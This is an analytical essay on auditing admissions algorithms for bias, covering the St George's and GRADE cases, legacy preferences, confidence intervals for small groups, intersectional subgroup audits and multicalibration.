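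The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. In *A racist episode*, Joe Collier (2020), then a senior lecturer, recalls asking an administrator in November 1986 to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, which gave a score of 19, and then as female and non-Caucasian, which gave 37. Lower scores were better, and the change would have turned an interview into a rejection. Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race discrimination law, and it found the school guilty of discrimination. Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988) records a minister telling Parliament on 29 February 1988 that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures.

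IEEE Spectrum reports that the Commission found a penalty of up to 15 points for a non-European name and three points on average for being a woman. Together these add up to the 18-point difference between Collier's two scores, although the magazine describes the points as subtracted and, on Collier's account, the program must have added them. The editorial says that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview because of their sex or race. The school interviewed about a quarter of applicants, or 500, so that is up to one lost interview for every eight it gave.

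The editorial also says that the program introduced no new bias and merely reflected what was already in the system. That is probably right, since Franglen built the rules from the panel's own choices, but the 90–95% figure cannot establish it, because high overall agreement is compatible with serious harm to a small group. If the panel had been perfectly fair and the program alone had denied 60 people interviews, the two would still have agreed about the other 1,940 applicants, or 97%.

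If the editorial is right, the program would have passed a comparison with the panel within each group, because both would have rejected the same people. Comparing St George's with other schools would also have missed the bias. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School, so it looked like one of the fairer schools in London. Collier's experiment worked because it tested the program's behaviour without using the panel's decisions.

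The Commission recommended that the national application form ask about racial origin, because the share of minority students in a school means little without their share of applicants. It also held that all staff involved in selection are responsible for finding out what a program contains. Many at St George's did not know, and those who did failed to report the bias.

### GRADE at the University of Texas

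The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a model called GRADE on its PhD applications from 2013 to 2019. Waters and Miikkulainen trained it on 1,467 applications from 2009–2012 and used it to score the 588 that arrived for 2013 (*GRADE*, 2013). Reviewers had to read in full only the 148 files in the middle of the ranking. For the top 27 and the bottom 413, they could check GRADE's score and move on if they agreed. The department needed 362 full reviews in 2013, compared with 1,125 reviews for 545 files in 2011.

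GRADE predicted the committee's decision correctly for 87.1% of applicants. A program that rejected everybody would have scored 84.4%, or about 16 fewer correct decisions, because the committee admitted only 92 people. GRADE's developers acknowledge that the improvement is small. (The paper gives the number rejected as 546, which must be a mistake for 496.)

Even this comparison favours GRADE, because the committee's decisions were not independent of it. A reviewer who checked GRADE's score and agreed with it did not have to enter another, and the committee then ranked the applicant by GRADE's score. In the 2012 trial, reviewers did not see GRADE's output, which would have been a cleaner test, but the paper reports accuracy for 2013. The developers also expected GRADE to improve as each year's decisions joined the training data. Some of that improvement would have come from training GRADE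 on decisions it had influenced.

The developers made one check for bias. They gave the model each applicant's gender, ethnicity and national origin. It assigned all three zero weight, and they concluded that the department's decisions "are based on academic merit". The method does not support so strong a conclusion. GRADE's training procedure penalises nonzero weights, so a feature keeps one only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Only 58 of 427 features did. With fewer than 1,500 past files, gender could easily have received zero weight even if it had a real but modest effect.

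Other features could also have captured the effect. The model gave one of its heaviest weights to the past admission odds of applicants from the same university, and another set of features sorted universities into "elite", "good" and "other" based on a survey of the department's professors. Critics told Inside Higher Ed that such a scheme might disadvantage women's colleges and historically Black universities. If the committee had undervalued graduates of those universities, the university features would have reflected that bias, and race might have had no further predictive value.

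Critics drew attention to GRADE in late 2020. On 1 December, while its developers were presenting the system to physicists at the University of Maryland, the department tweeted that it had phased GRADE out because of its potential to encode bias. The university later said the software had become too hard to maintain, according to The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020). Miikkulainen told The Register that GRADE had added no bias, as far as the team could measure. Nobody seems to have compared its scores across groups, which surprised Manish Raghavan, a Cornell researcher interviewed by Inside Higher Ed. So there is neither a finding against GRADE like the one against St George's nor good evidence in its favour.

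Steve Rolston, who chaired the Maryland physics department, told Inside Higher Ed that anyone can check whether a program has correctly picked out pictures of dogs, but that in admissions "there's no obvious correct answer". The Texas committee's scores support his point. On a scale from 0 to 5, two human reviewers came within 0.2 of each other on 50.3% of files, while GRADE came within 0.2 of the human reviewer on 40%.

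### What a group's admission rate shows

Legacy applicants are a good test of how much past decisions can prove, because colleges openly favour them. In Lee and colleagues' test data, the university admitted about 35% of legacy applicants, compared with 21% of URM applicants, 18% of women and 11.7% of all applicants. The higher legacy rate proves neither favouritism nor that the children of alumni are better applicants.

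Timing could account for much of the gap. The university admitted 28.1% of early applicants and 9.4% of regular ones, and children of alumni may well be more likely to apply early to their parents' college. The study does not report how many did. If 70% of them had applied early and the university had admitted them at the same rate as everyone else in each round, 22.5% would have been admitted. If all had applied early, the figure would be 28.1%. Timing might therefore explain between none and about 70% of the gap. Recruited athletes, who often push up early admission rates, did not do so here because the researchers had removed them from the data.

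The difference between the legacy and early-round admission rates may also be due to chance. With only 80 legacy applicants, the 95% interval for their admission rate runs from about 25% to 46%, which includes the early-round rate.

Any part of the gap that timing and chance don't explain could come from stronger applications, a preference, or both, and the same is true for the other two groups. The university may have favoured women, the women who applied may have had better records, or more of them may have chosen majors with more room. A gap in the opposite direction would be just as ambiguous.

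### The measured advantage of legacy applicants

To separate legacy preference from applicant strength, a researcher has to compare legacies with similar applicants who are not legacies. The most detailed attempt is *Legacy and Athlete Preferences at Harvard* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2020), which uses data that Harvard had to disclose in the affirmative action lawsuit. It covers 166,727 domestic applications for the classes of 2014 to 2019, and its model includes hundreds of characteristics, among them the ratings given by Harvard's own readers. The paper estimates that being a legacy multiplies an applicant's odds of admission by more than eight. For a white applicant with a 10% chance of admission, multiplying the odds by eight raises them from 1 to 9 to 8 to 9, which is a 47% chance.

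The study also shows why raw admission rates are misleading. The researchers grouped legacies with the children of staff and with applicants on the dean's interest list, which includes relatives of donors. On average, these applicants had better ratings than typical applicants, but those Harvard admitted had worse ratings than typical admitted students in most categories. The group would therefore have had a high admission rate even without help, though the lower ratings of its admitted students suggest that it also got help.

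Arcidiacono was an expert witness for Students for Fair Admissions in that lawsuit, and Kinsler was a consultant to the group. Both disclose this and say that the group did not fund the paper. The model also takes Harvard's ratings at face value. If application readers gave legacies generous personal ratings because they were legacies, the model treats part of the legacy preference as merit and understates the preference. Missing information about applicants could instead lead the model to overstate it.

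Earlier studies of other selective colleges found that legacy status roughly tripled the odds of admission, compared with a factor of eight in the Harvard model. Harvard may favour legacies more than other colleges do, but part of the difference comes from how logistic models work. The odds ratio on any one variable tends to grow as the other variables explain more of the decisions, and the Harvard model explains much more than an earlier model of three elite universities did. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable.

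Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders*, linked admissions records to tax records and test scores to compare how legacy applicants fared at their parents' college and at other Ivy-Plus colleges (the eight Ivy League universities, Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago). Among applicants with comparable scores, legacies were more likely to get into the college their parents attended, especially if the parents had high incomes. In a summary of the research, Deming (2023) reports that legacies from the richest 1% of families were five times as likely to get in as peers with comparable credentials. Legacies had no such advantage at the other Ivy-Plus colleges. If they were better in ways that test scores miss, those colleges should have favored them too. This comparison cannot rule out every other explanation, since a student might, for example, apply early to the parents'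 college and only later to the others.

Neither study covers the university that Lee and colleagues examined, but both found a large legacy preference at the kind of college that has too many applications to read. A classifier trained on such a college's past decisions would learn that preference. Suppose the model gave legacy applicants an average probability of 35% and the college had admitted 35% of them. The model would be perfectly calibrated for the group on average, regardless of how much of the 35% came from a preference, even one that state law has since banned.

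Fidelity also depends on which year's decisions are used as the standard. *Divergent* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2024) examined 18 years of Harvard data and found that applications from legacies and athletes stayed flat while everyone else's grew. Legacies and athletes kept the same share of places, so their advantage must have grown. The 2020 paper reports that the two groups' combined admission rate rose from four times that of other domestic applicants for the class of 2000 to nine times for the class of 2017. A model trained on the earlier decisions and judged against the later ones would appear biased against legacies.

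### Other targets for the model

Since the officers' decisions are a doubtful standard, a college could instead train a classifier to predict something it can observe later, such as grades or graduation. Chetty and colleagues found that the factors that give rich applicants an edge in admissions, including legacy preference, were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with success after college, while test scores predicted it well. A classifier trained to predict later success would therefore probably give legacy status little weight.

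Colleges know outcomes such as graduation only for the applicants they admitted who then enrolled. In Lee and colleagues' test data, 309 of 2,650 applicants were admitted, so at least 88% have no outcome at that university. The students who do have one are also unusual, because admissions officers chose them partly for qualities that were not in the model's data. Suppose 100 applicants have weak grades. Ten of them have superb recommendation letters and a 90% chance of graduating, and the rest have a 50% chance. The college admits only the ten. A model trained on their outcomes without the letters would predict that applicants with weak grades graduate 90% of the time, but the true rate for all 100 is 54%.

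A college could get around this by admitting some applicants at random near the cutoff and following them, though few would consider it. Or it could use national data on students at many kinds of college. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) used a nationally representative survey, the Education Longitudinal Study of 2002, and found that models using the standard features predicted college success less accurately for racially minoritized students. The common technical remedies mostly failed to remove the gaps. The Danish models of degree completion had a similar problem. Changing the target from admission to success in college replaces the officers' biases with whatever makes it harder for some students to finish, including poor support from the college.

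There is also no neutral definition of success. Chetty and colleagues estimate that attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of an average flagship public university raises a student's chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by 50% and almost triples the chance of working at a prestigious firm. A college might want the applicants who are most likely to do well or those who would benefit most from admission. These could be different people, so somebody has to choose which target the model uses.

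Others have tried to avoid the question by measuring consistency. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness And Performance In Harmony*, studied 870 applicants to a university in Singapore. For each applicant, they found the five others with the most similar files and checked how closely the outcomes matched. Consistency was 60% for the university's own offers and 78% for the best model, which the researchers took as evidence that the model was fairer than the human decision-makers.

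The consistency measure is too easy to satisfy. A program that rejected every applicant would score 100%. So could one that gave every woman the same penalty, if the files counted as similar came from people of the same sex. The St George's program treated like cases alike, which was one of Franglen's aims in writing it. Consistency is worth having because an applicant's outcome should not depend on which officer reads the file, but it does not show that the rule is fair.

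### Limited places

Even if every officer were fair and consistent, past decisions would still be an unreliable standard because places are limited. In an example from Lee and colleagues, once a college has admitted a cellist for its orchestra, the next cellist's chances fall, even though their file is unchanged.

Dong and colleagues, who showed that models struggle to reproduce such choices, define this problem precisely. They call an admission rule *d*-unstable if one extra applicant can change the outcome for at most *d* of the existing ones. A rule with no limit on places can have *d* = 0. A college that fills a fixed number of places always has *d* of at least 1, because admitting the extra applicant means rejecting someone else. The number can be larger. For example, a music director might want equal numbers of violinists and cellists but run out of cellists and give the leftover places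 to bassists. If one more cellist applies, the director admits the cellist and a previously rejected violinist and drops two bassists, which changes the results of three existing applicants.

A second quantity, variability, applies to rules where each newcomer displaces at most one person. It is the number of different people who might be displaced, depending on who the newcomer is. Variability is 1 for a college that ranks everyone on one scale, and can be 2 for a college that fills half its places by English results and half by maths results. A model that admits applicants from the top of a ranked list can match a rule with a fixed number of places only if the rule's instability and variability are both 1.

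Their New York City test covered 199 high school programs, whose admission rules are public, so the researchers could work out who would have got in under any mix of applicants. They trained models on the 2021 applicants, then swapped in more and more applicants from 2022. Accuracy fell even for the 2021 applicants who remained, although the models had seen them in training. Their files and the rules had not changed, but they now faced different competitors, and some who would have been admitted before no longer would be. Under invented rules with no limit on places, accuracy hardly changed.

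Programs that reserved seats to increase diversity had higher variability than otherwise identical programs, which complicates subgroup audits. Suppose a college admits 100 women and 100 men every year to keep the class balanced. If 1,000 women apply one year, it admits 10% of them. If 1,250 equally good women apply the next year, it admits 8%, but a model trained on the first year still predicts 10%. An auditor would find that the model overestimates women's admission rate by a quarter and might look for bias, although only the number of applicants changed.

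GRADE marked down applicants in machine learning and robotics because the department received so many good ones. The number admitted in each field depended on how many students professors requested, so a weight learned from 2009–2012 data would be wrong as soon as those requests changed.

### Fidelity as a target for ordering files

The best defence of past decisions as a standard applies to tools that only set the order in which officers read files, as Lee and colleagues insist their model does. If officers read every file and apply the college's own criteria, the tool's job is to put the applicants they will admit near the top, and their decisions are the correct standard for it. A college that thinks its decisions are unfair should change them, and a model retrained on the new decisions will reflect the change. The realistic alternative, an SAT-based sort, missed more than twice as many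 admitted applicants as the model did.

The argument is persuasive for a college that reads everything with the same care, but that is hard to keep up. St George's and the Texas department both adopted their programs to save reading time. The St George's program came to determine who got an interview, and at Texas an application with a low score usually got one quick check.

Lee and colleagues recognise part of this danger, warning that thoughtless use of such a model can "cement existing inequities". They want a governance process that keeps the model in line with the college's values as these change. They also suggest using the model to question past habits. For example, a college could aim to double the admission rate in the lowest pools, so that officers look harder there for good applicants who do not fit the usual profile.

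A college that accepts fidelity to past decisions as its target should therefore examine those decisions before training a model on them. It can compare legacy and other applicants with similar records, round by round, as the Harvard study did, and do the same for women and for each racial group. An admissions office already has the data for this, which outsiders could get at Harvard only through a lawsuit.

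## Small groups and combinations of groups

An admissions office may have all the data an audit needs but too few applicants in some of the groups being audited. Lee and colleagues had only about 80 legacy applicants in their test data, an average of about eight in each of the ten score pools. The capture rate for legacy applicants depends only on the 28 whom the university had admitted.

### Intervals for small groups

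If the model had put all 28 admitted legacy applicants in its Top pool, its capture rate would be 100%. But a model that misses one admitted legacy applicant in twenty on average would also get a perfect result about a quarter of the time. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. The textbook formula adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for an observed rate *p* among *n* people. With *p* = 1, this interval has no width, so the formula fails here.

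The exact method, which statisticians also call the Clopper-Pearson interval, works for groups of any size, and Lee and colleagues used it in the charts of their ten pools. The auditor takes each possible true rate and calculates how often it would produce a count at least as high as the observed one. The rate at which this happens 2.5% of the time is the lower limit. The same calculation for counts at least as low gives the upper limit. If a model captures *k* of *n* admitted applicants, the lower limit *L* solves

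Σ C(*n*, *i*) *L*^*i* (1 − *L*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.025, summing from *i* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. When the model captures everyone, only the last term remains, so *L*^*n* = 0.025 and *L* = 0.025^(1/*n*). For 28 of 28 the lower limit is 88%. For 3 of 3 it is 29%, so a perfect result on three people is compatible with a model that misses 70% of their group.

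The study does not give capture rates by group. The table shows how precise those rates would have been if the model had captured about 92% of each group, as it did overall.

| | Admitted | Captured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (actual result) | 309 | 284 | 88–95% |
| Women (invented) | 140 | 129 | 86–96% |
| URM (invented) | 83 | 76 | 83–97% |
| Legacy (invented) | 28 | 26 | 76–99% |

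Ferrara suggests calculating in advance the smallest disparity that an audit could detect in a group of a given size. Anything smaller falls in what he calls a "no-power zone", where the data cannot show that the model is unfair. If the standard is a 92% capture rate, the model would have to miss at least six of the 28 admitted legacy applicants for the shortfall to be statistically significant. An audit would have an 80% chance of detecting such a shortfall only if the true capture rate for legacies were 73% or lower. At most five legacy applicants fell below the cutoff in the test data, so no result compatible with the published figures could have been significant.

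Finding a ten-point shortfall with the same reliability takes about 75 admitted applicants. The URM group had that many, but the legacy group did not. Lee and colleagues could have reached that number without new data by using five-fold cross-validation, in which researchers split the applications into five parts and build five models, each of which scores the part left out of its training. Each of the 13,248 applications would then have served once as a test case, giving roughly 400 legacy applicants and 140 legacy admits.

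### The study's significance tests

Lee and colleagues report a p-value of 0.025 for the fall in the capture rate after they removed the sensitive attributes. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two sorts were equally good. The chi-squared statistic for this comparison, 3.87, corresponds to a p-value of 0.049. The reported figure is half of that, so it is one-sided, meaning that it counts only differences in the direction the researchers expected. All the study's p-values for capture rates are one-sided, while those for the make-up of the Top pool are two-sided, and the study does not explain the difference. The p-value for the comparison between the reduced model and the SAT-based sort likewise rises from 0.058 to 0.117 when the test is two-sided.

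The tests also treat the 309 admitted applicants as two separate samples, although both sorts placed the same people. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired data, uses only the applicants whom the two sorts placed differently. If *b* admitted applicants were in the first sort's Top pool only and *c* in the second's only, the statistic is (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*). The study does not publish *b* and *c*, but the totals limit their possible values.

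The model missed 25 admitted applicants and the SAT-based sort missed 54. If both missed *m* of the same applicants, the statistic is 29²/(79 − 2*m*). Its lowest possible value, at *m* = 0, is 10.6, with a p-value of 0.001. The study's main finding therefore holds however many applicants both methods missed.

For the loss from removing sensitive attributes, the statistic is 15²/(65 − 2*m*), where *m* is the number of misses the two models share, because the reduced model missed 40. The p-value is 0.06 if they share none and falls below 0.05 if they share at least four. Two models built mostly from the same columns almost certainly shared more than four, so the evidence for a loss is probably stronger than the reported test suggests. For the reduced model and the SAT sort, the p-value ranges from 0.15 to less than 0.001 depending on the overlap, so the researchers have not shown that the two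 are similar.

### How fast the groups multiply

Lee and colleagues recommend that later work look at combinations of groups, which researchers call intersectional groups. Crossing two sexes, seven racial categories, first-generation status, three income bands and legacy status gives 2 × 7 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 168 cells. If the 2,650 test applicants were spread evenly, each cell would hold about 16 applicants and two admits, but real applicants are spread much less evenly. Half of the cells, 84, are for legacies, and the test set has only 80 legacy applicants. The university admitted 28 of them, so at least 56 of the 84 cells would have no admitted applicant and therefore no capture rate.

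Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count the groups that a European audit might need. Combining three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities gives 2,592 groups. That is about as many groups as there are applicants in Lee and colleagues' test data, and a group with only one applicant can only have a capture rate of 0 or 100%.

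If each of the 168 cells needs 75 admitted applicants, the auditor needs 12,600 in total. The university admitted about 1,530 people in the whole 2019–20 cycle, so collecting that many would take about eight years, even if admits were spread evenly over the cells and the applicants and the college's policies did not change.

### Disparities that separate checks miss

Auditors check combinations of attributes because checking one attribute at a time can miss a large disparity. Suppose a model selects applicants from four equally sized groups at these rates.

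| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants of colour | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| White applicants | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Both | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Separate audits by sex and by race can each find a 20% selection rate for both groups, even though the model selects white women three times as often as women of colour. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme example, in which a classifier selects every Black man and every white woman and nobody else. Kearns and colleagues call this problem fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour a party.

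Gaps cancel perfectly only by coincidence. They do so in the table because race and sex are unrelated and each splits the applicants in half. With the group sizes in Lee and colleagues' data, where women were 29% of applicants and URM applicants 15%, the same four rates would produce a gap of about 14 points between women and men, which an ordinary audit would detect.

Dilution is the more likely danger. If sex and URM status were unrelated in those data, about 113 of the 774 women would be URM applicants. Cutting the selection rate of those 113 by 20 percentage points would lower the rate for all women by about three points, which an auditor could easily attribute to chance.

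Real models show such patterns. Kong (2022), in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, recounts Buolamwini and Gebru's well-known test of three commercial face-analysis programs, whose error rates were 21–35% for Black women, 1–12% for Black men, 2–7% for white women and close to zero for white men. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises experiments on several common methods of making a model fair. The resulting models frequently passed the check for each attribute but still had substantial gaps between combinations of attributes.

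### Searching the groups with a second model

Kearns and colleagues propose an automatic search for the worst-treated group. The auditor needs each applicant's protected attributes and the classifier's output, plus the true outcomes if the measure uses them, but not the classifier's other inputs. The auditor chooses a family of possible groups, such as every combination of attributes, or every group that can be defined by a cutoff on a weighted sum of attributes. For each group *g*, let α be its share of all applicants and β the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate. The classifier passes with tolerance γ if α × β ≤ γ for every group in the family.

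Checking the groups one by one soon becomes impractical, so the auditor turns the search into a prediction problem. A second model tries to predict, from the protected attributes alone, whom the classifier selected. If it can, the rule it uses describes a group that the classifier treats differently. For a classifier that selects half of all applicants, the link is exact. A rule that guesses "selected" for everybody in the group and "not selected" for everybody else is right with probability

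1/2 + 2αβ

when the group's rate is above average (if it is below average, the reverse guess is right this often). The rule with the best predictions therefore identifies the group with the largest α × β. In the example with Black men and white women, α and β are both one half, and the rule predicts every decision.

Kearns and colleagues proved that searching combinations of groups for unequal treatment is as hard as finding a rule that does slightly better than guessing, a standard problem in learning theory. No fast method can solve that problem in every case, even for simple families of groups. Ordinary learning programs often solve it well enough in practice, and the researchers used linear regression to search for groups across 18 protected attributes in a data set on crime in American communities.

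They also built a repair method. One program, the Learner, trains a classifier, and another, the Auditor, finds the group with the worst weighted gap. The Learner then retrains with a heavier penalty for errors on that group. After many rounds, the result is a mixture of classifiers from which the system draws one at random for each decision, so an applicant's place in the Top pool would depend partly on chance. An American college that retrained a model until its racial gaps closed would also face the unsettled legal question of whether a college may choose a model for its racial results, so the audit is easier to use than the repair.

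### Smaller groups and looser standards

The method's weak point is the weight α. These results come from applying it to the selection rates of Lee and colleagues' model, compared with 57% for all applicants.

| | Share of applicants (α) | Gap (β) | α × β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 29.2% | 21 points | 0.06 |
| URM | 14.6% | 32 points | 0.05 |
| Legacy | 3.0% | 38 points | 0.01 |

Legacy applicants have the largest gap but the smallest score. With a tolerance of 0.02, the audit would flag the model's treatment of women and URM applicants but not of legacy applicants. With a tolerance of 0.01, no group smaller than 1% of applicants could fail, because a gap cannot exceed 100 percentage points.

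Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people an audit is meant to protect, since disadvantaged groups are often small in the data. They add that it rewards ignorance. In their example, a model is right about 15% of a small group and 85% of everyone. If the group is 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.007. If the developer collects more data, so that the group becomes 20%, the gap rises to 0.14 although the model is no worse. (The paper gives 0.014, which must be a slip.)

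Kearns and colleagues argue that the weighting is necessary because nobody can estimate a rate reliably from a handful of people. They are right about the estimate, but an audit that cannot measure how the model treats a group should report the result as unknown, and the weighted score reports a pass. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025), which presents a method for training fair models, handles small groups more openly. It excludes combinations with too few members, because equal results among a few people would not guarantee equal results among future applicants, but keeps the larger groups to which those people also belong.

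Himmelreich and colleagues prefer to set a minimum performance *c* that the model must reach for every group, rather than compare groups with each other. They describe two ways to test whether it does. The optimist presumes that the model meets the minimum and rejects it only if some group's result is clearly below *c*. The pessimist presumes that the model doesn't meet the minimum and accepts it only if every group's result is clearly above *c*.

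With a floor of 80% for the capture rate and exact one-sided limits, the invented results above give a lower limit of about 85% for URM admits (76 of 83) and 79% for legacy admits (26 of 28). The pessimist therefore approves the model for URM applicants but not for legacy applicants, although the observed rate is slightly higher for legacy admits. The optimist approves it for both groups, but would also approve a model that captured only one of a group's three admits, because a true rate of 80% could produce that result.

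The pessimist's test suits admissions better because it gives the college a reason to collect more data on small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues worried that the optimist's test might discourage this, though both measures tended to improve when they trained models on growing samples of 18 public data sets. They calculate the limits with a textbook formula, under which a group of three with three successes would pass even the pessimist's test at any floor below 100%. They offer the tests as illustrations, and an auditor can substitute exact limits. A floor also has the drawback of allowing gaps between groups, since a model that captures 99% of one group and 82% of another passes.

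### False alarms

Testing many groups produces apparent disparities even when the model has none. If an audit covers 150 groups with two admitted applicants each, and the model captures 92% of admitted applicants whatever their group, then on average 127 groups will show a capture rate of 100%, 22 will show 50% and one will show 0%. An auditor who took these rates at face value would wrongly report large disparities between groups.

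Significance tests reduce the problem without removing it. At the usual 5% level, 168 tests of a fair model would raise about eight false alarms, or somewhat fewer with exact tests, whose false-alarm rate in small groups is usually below 5%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, but it also causes the audit to miss more real disparities. In a group with 28 admits, the model would have to miss ten of them to trigger an alarm, compared with six for a single test. Himmelreich and colleagues mention another approach, in which Cherian and Candès (2023) resample the data many times to obtain limits that hold for all the groups at once.

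The problem is worse when a program chooses the groups, because it can define a group by the classifier's errors. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of everyone it got wrong. They restrict the search to groups with a simple definition, for which a large enough sample makes the measured α × β close to the true value. This guarantee applies only to the product, so in a small group the gap itself can remain very uncertain even when the product is accurate.

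The safest approach for an admissions office is to search one year's applications for badly treated groups, then test the few it finds on the next year's applications. A pattern that came from chance will usually disappear in the second year, but a real one may also change because the applicants are different.

### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration in 2017, independently of Kearns and colleagues. It requires calibration at every score for every group in a large family, including overlapping groups. A first-generation Hispanic woman counts as a woman, as Hispanic, as first-generation and as a member of each combination.

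The model reaches this state through repeated corrections. A search program looks for a group and a score band in which predictions and outcomes differ by more than a set tolerance. Suppose it finds 60 first-generation Hispanic women with estimates around 0.10, of whom the college admitted 12, or 20%. It adds 0.10 to their estimates and searches again, since the change may have disturbed another group's calibration. Each correction brings the estimates closer to the outcomes overall, so the process eventually stops.

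The method is reliable only if the family includes the groups that matter, the search can find the errors, and each group and score band holds enough people to distinguish a real difference from chance. For example, 12 admits among 60 applicants give a 95% interval of about 11% to 32% for the admission rate. The method also treats the college's decisions as correct, so a multicalibrated model reproduces any preference in them more faithfully for every combination of groups. An American college could run the search to learn where its model is wrong, but it should not use the corrected scores to sort applicants, because the corrections can depend on race.

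### Borrowing information from larger groups

Another remedy for a group with too little data is to combine its data with data on related groups. The auditor fits a regression to all groups together and uses it to predict the small group's result from the attributes that define it. The final estimate is a weighted average of this prediction and the group's own result, which gets more weight the larger the group is.

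Suppose the model captured two of four admitted first-generation Hispanic women, and the results for women, Hispanic applicants and first-generation applicants suggest a rate of 90%. If the weight on the group's own result is *n*/(*n* + 20), where *n* is the number of admitted applicants in the group, the estimate is (4/24) × 50% + (20/24) × 90%, or 83%. With 50 captured out of 100, the same formula gives 57%, because the group's own result now gets five-sixths of the weight. In practice, auditors would estimate the 20 from the data. It is small if the groups' true rates differ a lot and large if they are similar.

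Miller and colleagues (2021) developed a Bayesian version for evaluating predictive models. It estimates the spread of scores within each group. Herlihy and colleagues (2024) developed a version based on regression. Ferrara uses Bayesian methods only for small groups and ordinary significance tests for large ones.

Pooled estimates vary much less than raw rates and are usually closer to the truth on average. But they depend on the assumption that a combination resembles the groups it combines, which intersectional audits exist to test. In the example with rates of 10% and 30%, a regression on sex and race separately would predict 20% for all four groups. With few data, the pooled estimates would stay close to 20% and hide the disparity. The auditor can add terms for particular combinations, but estimating them requires enough people in each one. A pooled estimate should therefore appear beside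 the raw count, so that readers can see how much of the estimate comes from the group's own data.

### Which combinations matter

Statistical methods don't determine which groups an audit should cover. Kong argues that requiring equal results across combinations of attributes leads to a dilemma. If the auditor considers every attribute, the groups keep splitting until only individuals are left (30 yes-or-no attributes produce more than a billion groups). If the auditor stops earlier, the choice of where to stop is arbitrary, which is the same objection made to checking race and sex separately.

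Kong imagines a company whose past records favour Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees over Asian men with American citizenship and West Coast degrees. Asian women also do badly in its records. An auditor would find it hard to choose which groups to protect, because the data cannot show whether the second group of men needs protection, as Asian women do, or whether its results are a coincidence.

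Wu and colleagues raise a similar objection in criminal justice, where a survey with six religions, seven races and 20 countries of origin already yields 840 combinations. Auditors could check only the attributes the law protects, but Kong replies that the law changes, and that protection against discrimination based on sexual orientation, for example, came late.

Kong objects to restricting audits to groups large enough to measure, because a group may be small as a result of the discrimination under study. Black people earned 1.1% of doctorates in American philosophy departments, according to a 2018 survey, and one 2016 estimate found that only about 40 Black women had ever earned one. An admissions audit in that field would include too few Black women to support reliable conclusions about them.

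Kong argues that equal admission rates may not be fair. Suppose 30 white men and three Black women apply to a graduate programme and a model gives everyone a 33% chance. It admits ten white men and one Black woman, which leaves the department's makeup unchanged. Kong thinks fairness may require admitting two or all three of the women. American law no longer allows this, and many people would call it unfair to the other applicants. The admission rate also means little in a group of three, because one decision moves it by 33 percentage points.

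Kong's more fundamental objection is that splitting people by attributes diverts attention from what disadvantages them, such as poor schools or a hostile department. A list of 168 selection rates doesn't explain the gaps between them, but it may show the college where to look for an explanation. If a model ranks Black women low, for example, the college has to know that before it can find out why.

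Kong is right that any choice of groups is open to challenge. The best response is for a college to publish a short list of combinations before it sees any results, with its reasons (evidence of past harm, or a disparity that applicants have complained about), and to report anything else it finds as a lead to follow up. This would also limit false alarms, because a planned test of six groups needs a much weaker correction for multiple testing than a search through 168.

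### A search in graduate admissions

In the Virginia Tech master's thesis *Identifying, Measuring, and Addressing Algorithmic Bias in AI Admission Systems*, Prakash (2025) searched for combinations of groups in real applications to the computer science department of an unnamed large public research university. After dropping a programme with only two years of records, Prakash had 9,315 master's and doctoral applications from 2014 to 2024, without essays or recommendation letters.

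Subgroup discovery tries combinations of attribute values and ranks them by a score that rewards both a group's size and its distance from the average outcome. Applicants born in the United States were 2.46 times as likely to be accepted as the average applicant. The figure was 2.67 for white applicants born there and 2.62 for white men born there. Applicants born in India were 1.23 times as likely as average to be rejected (1.25 for men and 1.20 for women). Country of birth accounts for most of the pattern, and adding race or sex changes it only slightly. Prakash warns that a difference in outcomes need not mean that reviewers were biased, since American applicants may, for example, have come from the same university or from programmes the reviewers knew.

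The search was unlikely to find small groups because its quality score favours large ones. The smallest combination on Prakash's lists had about 400 applicants. The thesis describes its coverage figures as shares of all applications, but they fit its other totals only as shares of the accepted or rejected ones. Of the 883 applicants who were American citizens, 6% reported their race as Black and 1% as American Indian, or about 53 and nine people over the whole period. Prakash also had to leave out first-generation status because too few applicants had reported it.

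Prakash then trained a neural network on applications up to 2022 and tested it on the 1,486 from 2024, but audited it one attribute at a time. The thesis reports that the model amplified gender bias by 551% and favoured men, but its own table shows that the model favoured women and the few applicants who recorded their gender as neutral. The model selected this group at 1.29 times the men's rate, while past decisions had accepted them at 0.96 times the men's rate. The 551% figure is large because the gap in past decisions was small.

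Trying to correct a disparity in one attribute can affect disparities in another. Prakash reweighted the training data to help applicants who were not American citizens. After retraining, their selection rate fell from 25% of the citizens' rate to 8%. The ratio between racial groups, with Asian and white applicants as the comparison group, also moved further from equality, from 1.35 to 2.21. An audit of citizenship alone would have missed the change in the racial ratio.

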